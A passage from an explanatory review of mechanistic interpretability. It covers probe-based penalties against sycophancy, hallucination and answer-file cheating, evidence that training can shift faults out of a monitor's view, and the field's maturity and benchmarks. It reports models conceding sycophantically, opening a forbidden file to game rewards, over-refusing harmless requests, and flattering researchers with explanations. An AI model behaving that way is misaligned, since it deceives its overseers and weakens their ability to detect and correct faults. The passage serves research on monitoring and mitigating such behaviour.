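The unguided methods did less well in a case where the fault was hard to find in the data. OLMo 3, an open language model, becomes more sycophantic during a stage of training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Fel and colleagues measured this by having a user dispute the model's answer to a factual question and counting how often the model conceded. Yet a language model used to judge the training pairs found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of them, and more often in the rejected answer than in the preferred one.

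A likely explanation is that a large model wrote most of the preferred answers and a small one wrote the rejected ones. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, so training towards its style may pass on sycophancy even when no single answer is sycophantic.

Fel and colleagues added a penalty for relying on the sycophancy direction. For each answer, they multiplied the activation's reading along the direction by the amount that a small increase in the reading would raise the model's preference for that answer:

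- reading 3, influence 0.5: contribution 1.5, penalty 1.5² = 2.25
- reading 3, influence 0.1: contribution 0.3, penalty 0.3² = 0.09

These numbers are invented, and the researchers also multiplied the penalty by a strength they chose. In the second line, the model recognises sycophancy as clearly as before but hardly uses that recognition to choose an answer. The recognition is worth keeping because a model needs it to discuss or avoid sycophancy.

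With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model gained nearly all the benefits of the training stage while its sycophancy stayed about the same. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering had moderate success. Filtering the data, changing the rewards for individual answers and inoculation prompting all reduced useful learning along with sycophancy, much as gentler training would have.

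This is some of the best evidence for the fifth premise, that knowledge of the internals gives developers a better result than they could get without it. The researchers computed the direction as a difference of averages, so they did not need to identify a circuit for sycophancy. The form of the penalty mattered, as several similar penalties failed.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Developers can easily reward a correct sum, but checking every claim in a long essay is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to do this more cheaply. Their earlier Goodfire study concerned hallucination in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters:

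1. The model answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, labelled the factual claims as supported or not.
2. The researchers trained one probe to find claims and another to judge whether each was a hallucination, using activations from a frozen copy of Gemma.
3. When the second probe flagged a claim, they asked the model in a separate conversation to maintain, retract or correct it.
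4. Two more probes, also reading the frozen copy, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model hallucinating less by itself. Another 13 came from corrections that resolved false claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by about 31%, so a large part of the benefit did not depend on the training. The 58% figure also includes the effect of choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

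Without inserted corrections, the model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Most standard abilities were unchanged, although its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The monitoring caught only 56% of the remaining hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those caught. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any consistent mistakes it made would affect both.

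The probes provided information that was hard to get from the model's words. Using them to choose the best of 256 corrections gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than having Gemma grade its own corrections in writing. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,818, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064. The lower cost makes the probes useful for checking claims, even though they do not explain why the model hallucinates.

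### Discouraging a model from opening the answer file

Fel and colleagues used a similar method against cheating. The model Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target. A file contained the exact number, but the researchers told the model not to open it. The model could still get full marks honestly, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

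A correct solution on the first attempt earned 1 point, one on the second earned 0.9, and failure earned nothing. The researchers then adjusted each reward with a probe that they had trained to recognise forbidden actions from the model's activations. For every puzzle they compared 32 attempts:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (probe score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Here λ was at most 0.4. At that maximum, a cheating run that earned 1 point but scored 1.5 standard deviations above average would end up with 0.4 points, while an honest run that earned 0.9 and scored half a standard deviation below average would end up with 1.1.

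With ordinary rewards, the share of runs in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. Penalties based on the internal signal nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and honest solutions eventually reached 96% to 98%. The researchers also tried discarding every run in which the model opened the file, which requires no knowledge of the internals, but it worked in only one of three attempts. They did not include the simpler option of deducting points whenever a program detected that the model had opened the file. That might have worked just as well against this cheat, so the probe would be more valuable against cheating that no program can detect.

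The effect carried over to chess puzzles, which had another forbidden file and played no part in the training:

| Training on number puzzles | Opened the chess file | Solved the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary rewards | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a frozen model's activations | at most 0.4% | 71% |

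Reducing harmful answers had a clearer drawback. In two smaller models, the frozen-model method lowered a harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the models then refused 14% to 20% of harmless test requests written to look dangerous. With an earlier probe-based method, models refused only 2% to 10% of these requests, but their answers remained more harmful. When training continued for much longer, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still received good scores.

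### Whether the fault moves out of sight

The main objection to all these methods, raised in the debate over the pragmatic programme, is that training against an internal signal may teach the model to represent the fault elsewhere. The fault would then remain, but developers would have lost a means of detecting it. Some researchers therefore think nobody should train on such signals.

Goodfire replies that the danger depends on how developers use the signal. Its principle is "not fighting backprop". Backprop, or backpropagation, is the procedure that works out how each weight should change to improve the result. If the data rewards a concept and developers only block one direction for it, training will eventually find another. Goodfire instead recommends changing how training rewards the behaviour, so that behaving well is the easiest way for the model to improve.

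Fel and colleagues compared two ways of using a probe's score. In one, training could lower the score by changing the activations directly. In the other, the score affected only the reward, so training made low-scoring answers more likely without directly adjusting how the model represented a given answer. They then tested how well the original probe still detected the fault, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

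| Fault | Before training | Activations changed directly | Reward only | New probe after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the answer file | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

The objection was therefore right about the first method, which made the original probe nearly useless for detecting cheating, although a newly trained probe could still detect it from the activations. With the reward-only method, the original probe mostly kept working. Similarly, Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy.

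Independent evidence is less favourable. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that an ordinary reward penalty can be enough to shift a model's representations away from a probe. Keeping the probe's score out of the direct weight adjustments therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it. Fel and colleagues accept that longer training can also weaken the original probe, even when a frozen model supplies the score.

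Retraining the probe is not always enough either. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed an unwanted feature and located it again. After enough rounds, an ordinary probe could barely detect the feature, but the network still used it, and only a more complex probe could read it. Retraining also requires labelled examples, and researchers have none for a fault they have not yet noticed.

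The largest of these language models had 32 billion parameters. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, estimates that the tested models were roughly 1/300th the size of leading systems. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to read, but it is unknown whether the probes would keep working throughout the much longer training of such systems. Naomi Saphra, who had commented on a draft of Fel and colleagues' paper, told Booth that the work could be a breakthrough, but that its practical use will depend partly on whether the gains justify the effort of identifying the patterns.

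Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. The two sets would have to differ in more than the layer they read. In the harmfulness experiments, the direct method applied its penalty at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. A developer who had kept a probe at layer 12 as an independent check would have found that training had weakened it too.

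## Why the field is still immature

In a mature field, researchers would agree on what units to study and what counts as evidence. Their results would build on each other, they would often predict an experiment's outcome before running it, and engineers would routinely use their methods. Mechanistic interpretability doesn't fully meet any of these standards, but it is closer to some than to others.

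### How the field measures up

The most basic disagreement, still unresolved, is over whether to study neurons, directions or dictionary items as the units of a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by more than two dozen researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, lists how to divide a network into parts among the field's unsolved problems.

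Standards of evidence exist, but nobody has to meet them. Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on five dimensions. Three of them concern how accurately it attributes a behaviour to parts, how much of the behaviour it covers, and whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific. The other two, stability and usefulness to people, get less attention. Stability means that a finding survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a prompt:

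consistency = 1 − (variance of the effects ÷ average squared effect)

If ablating a head lowers a flattery score by 6, 4 and 2 points on three wordings of a request, the consistency is 1 − 2.67 ÷ 18.67 = 0.86, where 2.67 is the variance of the changes and 18.67 is the mean of their squares. If the changes are 6, 0 and −6, the consistency is 0. Researchers can measure usefulness by asking people to predict a model's answers with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, the usefulness score is 15 points. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be meaningless to a doctor. Barez and colleagues accept that other measures could be equally reasonable and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary.

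Results do sometimes build on each other. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that covered them. This is healthy progress, but it took several teams to settle how very small networks do one kind of task.

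Prediction is less developed. Researchers have used a circuit to correctly predict some errors, and they have correctly predicted the direction of many steering side effects. Barez and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned a model would be afterwards. Each of these predictions covers a narrow range of cases.

Anthropic already examines activations in its audits, so some methods are in regular use. These methods are harder to rely on in a product because they can fail without warning the developer. For example, a steering direction that works on one set of prompts may work poorly on a related task.

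### A disputed name

Researchers can't even agree on who belongs to the field. One of the four uses of "mechanistic interpretability" that Saphra and Wiegreffe identify refers to a community of people and not to any method. They give an awkward example from a guide that Nanda wrote in 2022. It counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability and credited the technique to the paper on ROME, the method for editing facts. But it placed ROME itself, which relies on activation patching, outside the field. (Other researchers had applied the technique to neural networks two years before ROME.)

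The field is split between two research communities. Researchers in language processing were analysing the internals of neural networks by 2016 and held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. The newer community grew up largely outside that discipline, and many of its members joined because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Many language-processing researchers didn't know this work existed, and members of the newer community often didn't know the earlier literature.

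This slowed the field down. Language researchers had learned by 2018 that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. When sparse autoencoders became popular several years later, researchers had to learn a similar lesson about random networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe see signs that the communities are converging and credit the newcomers with much of the field's energy and popularity.

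### Six kinds of research

Barez and colleagues divide current work into six orientations. The last two columns give their own judgements, which are not measurements:

| Orientation | Aim | Measure of success | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer soon, without complete understanding | Results on proxy tasks | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Understand the whole mechanism | Faithful explanations that predict what the model does | Low | High |
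| Developmental | Explain how parts and abilities form in training | Signs of abrupt change that match the formation of a mechanism | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Forecast and shape behaviour through training | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | Agreement between a model's reports and its mechanisms | High | Low |
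| Automated | Find and explain parts with little human labour | Coverage and faithfulness | Medium | Low |

A typical developmental finding is that induction heads, the attention heads that detect repetition, appear abruptly during training, at about the time the model becomes much better at using earlier text. Introspective research starts from the fact that anyone can ask a model to explain itself, but rewording the question sometimes produces a contradictory explanation.

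Some work in these categories does not require looking inside the network. Barez and colleagues include under "across time" a study in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered information relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The 6.9-billion-parameter model still resisted learning this material after 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning.

A mature field can have several aims, as medicine does with its pathologists and surgeons, but in mechanistic interpretability success by one measure may count for little by another. A steering direction can do well on a proxy task while revealing almost nothing about the mechanism, and researchers may find a faithful circuit without learning how to make a useful repair.

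### What the MIB benchmark measures

Shared tests would make results easier to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose. Its tasks are the indirect object task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the test data is private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

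One half of the benchmark compares ways of finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections in a model by importance, and the benchmark tests circuits of many sizes, from the top 0.1% of connections to all of them:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

The score is a logit difference. Suppose circuits of four evenly spaced sizes have a faithfulness of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1. Ignoring how the benchmark weights the sizes, the average faithfulness is 0.85 and the average distance from 1 is 0.25. The circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 raises the average because it does the task better than the full model, but it also raises the average distance, where lower is better, because it doesn't behave like the full model.

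A form of attribution patching had the best overall results. Ordinary activation patching requires a separate run for each connection, which takes too long in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the output's sensitivity to small changes, and the best-performing version averages estimates from several points between two inputs. On Llama, this version's average distance from 1 was 0.01 for the indirect object task and 0.22 for the harder science questions, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

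Patching each connection exactly did not always work better than estimating its effect. On the indirect object task with a small Qwen model, exact patching scored 0.49, while the best method scored 0.02 (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is slow, so they ran it on too few examples. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss what happens when several are removed together.

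The researchers also trained a model to use a known circuit, so that they could check each method's results directly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the method that performed best overall scored 0.71 and a close relative scored 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random rankings. Results from one artificial model aren't enough to establish which method is best, but they show that reproducing a model's behaviour is not the same as recovering its true circuit.

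The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable. In 17 + 25, for example, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. If a model does the same, replacing its "carry" variable with the one from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. These are the percentages of swaps on Llama that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers:

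| Method | Position of the right answer | Country of a city | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| Selected entries of the activation vector | 66 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected dictionary items | 58 | 50 | 38 |
| The whole activation vector | 46 | 47 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it trains its directions to match the variable in question. Dictionary items did no better than the plain entries of the vector, which is a more informative result. Mueller and colleagues call these entries neurons, but most of them come from the residual stream. The recent studies that found readable neurons looked inside the MLPs, so this result counts against the dictionaries but provides little evidence about those neurons.

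No method did well at locating a variable for the carried one in addition problems, and on Gemma the results were no better than chance. The models may not have such a variable, or they may store it in a form that these methods can't detect. A poor score on the benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the method is bad or the hypothesis about the model is wrong.

High scores can be ambiguous too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using the benchmark, combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped to find circuits. Non-linear methods brought substantial gains in locating variables. But Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible enough mapping can score perfectly even on a network with random weights, so some of these gains may come from the mappings themselves. The benchmark's private indirect object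 data partly guards against this by testing on unfamiliar names.

The variable tests also leave out every example the model gets wrong, although developers most want to understand errors. Neither half of the benchmark measures whether a discovery would help repair a model.

### Youth, controls and incentives

The most charitable explanation for the field's immaturity is that it is young. The term "mechanistic interpretability" dates from 2020, and in medicine, 38 years passed between the discovery of the abnormal chromosome in chronic myeloid leukaemia and the first trial of imatinib. But research on the subject began long before the field had its name. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton was already studying the concepts that neurons represent, and sparse autoencoders build on research from the 1990s. More time will help only if researchers build on what they already know.

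Poor controls are a more specific reason for the field's immaturity, and they are easier to correct. Barez and colleagues complain that papers often feature carefully chosen examples, may omit failures, and don't always compare a new method with random activations or a simple alternative. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues were unusually open about how often attribution graphs fail to give insight.

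Incentives make the problem worse. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities concerned about AI risk have given the field millions of dollars, and that a promising result from Anthropic can redirect much of the field's work, as happened with sparse autoencoders in 2023. Researchers naturally follow a striking demonstration, though a study showing where the method fails may be more useful and attract less attention.

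Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Many recent language models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. A layer may have 8 experts or more than 256. Patching an activation can change which experts are used in later layers, so it is hard to separate the effect of the activation from the effect of using different experts. Researchers also often study small models, partly because training the features for attribution graphs on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time.

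Better funding and stricter reviewers could fix much of this, but the lack of theory is harder to fix. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers as continuing partners to clarify its concepts and refine its methods. Clearer concepts would help, but researchers also need a way to calculate what a group of parts will do.

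### The biologists and the radio

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) describes a field with plenty of results but no such theory. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Many of the papers contradicted each other, and models that had once seemed complete were failing. Lazebnik suspected the approach itself was at fault and imagined applying it to a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

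The biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios and open them. They sort the components by colour and shape, then remove them one at a time. One biologist finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire connects a long metal object to the rest of the radio, so they name the metal object the Most Important Component. Then a student discovers a graphite object and shows that the radio can play without the metal one. The two camps argue until a third researcher finds the switch that determines which object the radio needs.

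In the end they have a complete catalogue of the parts, the connections and the effects of removing them. They can use it to replace a burnt-out component, but it is little help if several adjustable components are out of tune, because no part looks wrong. A trained repairer could still fix the radio, because engineers describe circuits in a standard notation that includes the important values of each component. From these values, the repairer can work out what the whole circuit should do.

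Much interpretability research resembles the biologists' work. Researchers ablate a part, name it after what goes wrong, and later find a backup that does the same job. This can work well for a fault with one main cause. But if 100 components each add 0.1 too much to a chatbot's flattery score, correcting any one of them removes only 0.1 of the 10-point excess. Someone testing the components one at a time would find no effect large enough to report.

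Researchers know every connection in a neural network and its exact strength, an advantage they don't have with cells. But they lack a way to describe large groups of these connections and calculate how the groups will behave together. Elhage and colleagues' equations for transformers are a start, as is causal abstraction, but neither yet lets an engineer predict what a change to a large model will do.

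### Whether complexity sets a limit

Some of Lazebnik's colleagues thought that cells were too complex for an engineer's methods. Lazebnik replied that how complex a system seems depends on how well people understand it, and that even the radio would overwhelm an average biologist. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are less hopeful about neural networks. They argue that a network is a complex system whose behaviour depends on countless weak interactions, and that such systems rarely reduce to simple mechanisms; meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by following every molecule.

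Hendrycks and Hiscott's most interesting argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fit in a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If such a short description were adequate, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. A summary of the main patterns would also leave out the unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

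This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of an entire model. It is a weaker argument against explaining one behaviour. Similarly, the developers of imatinib did not need a short description of the cell. A summary also doesn't always hide the unusual cases. Wang and colleagues used the indirect object circuit to find an unusual case that causes errors, but they couldn't fully explain those errors, so the worry is partly right even for that small model.

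Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe the returns from the field's past work as "roughly nonexistent". In one case, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. In another, a team at DeepMind spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did a single task, but the parts of the model they identified worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

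That verdict dates from May 2025 and now looks too harsh. Since then, researchers with only a partial understanding of a model's internals have used them to limit sycophancy that they couldn't remove by filtering the data, and to trace unexpected answers in Russian to faulty training examples.

But these successes don't refute the argument from complexity, because neither required a complete circuit. They fit fairly well with the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks has worked on this approach, so he has a stake in the comparison. Representation engineering would count as mechanistic interpretability anyway under the broader definitions that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

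Models often keep most of their behaviour after losing an entire layer, which is another argument for studying these larger patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers can learn much less from individual components than from how they are organised. But researchers have explained some of this robustness mechanistically, by studying self-repair component by component. The limit seems to be on how short a complete explanation can be. How much this matters depends on the behaviour, and nobody has shown that most dangerous behaviours are simple enough to explain briefly.

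### AI agents as researchers

An explanation that is too long for a person may not be too long for a program. If the main obstacle is the number of parts, AI systems could do much of the work. A typical automated method, which Barez and colleagues describe, has three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from the model under study.
2. A language model reads text that activates a feature strongly and proposes a description, such as "Python code that reads or writes files".
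3. Another model uses the description to predict the feature's activations on new text. If the predictions are poor, the first model tries again.

Newer systems also explain circuits and audit models. In the neuron study by Tigges and colleagues, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote the descriptions. GPT-6 Astra inspected another model's weights, found a direction associated with that model's repetitive reasoning and changed it. In studies like these, agents already do much of the labour that once made the work slow. These examples don't show what share of the field's labour agents do, and people still chose the questions and judged the results.

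Automation can also quickly repeat a mistake across a whole model, whereas a person might notice the problem after a few odd cases. The tool in Cammarata's audit, for example, could misjudge any neuron that anticipates the next word. Barez and colleagues also warn that language models may report mainly positive results or give researchers the explanations they seem to want. If developers then use these explanations to improve the models that write them, the errors could reinforce themselves.

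Barez and colleagues therefore suggest that experts check a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%. For the dictionary of 2.1 million items that OpenAI used to study emergent misalignment, that would be 105,000 explanations. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person about five years of full-time work. A random sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about three percentage points, but would have less than a 0.1% chance of including any particular item, such as the one for a toxic persona.
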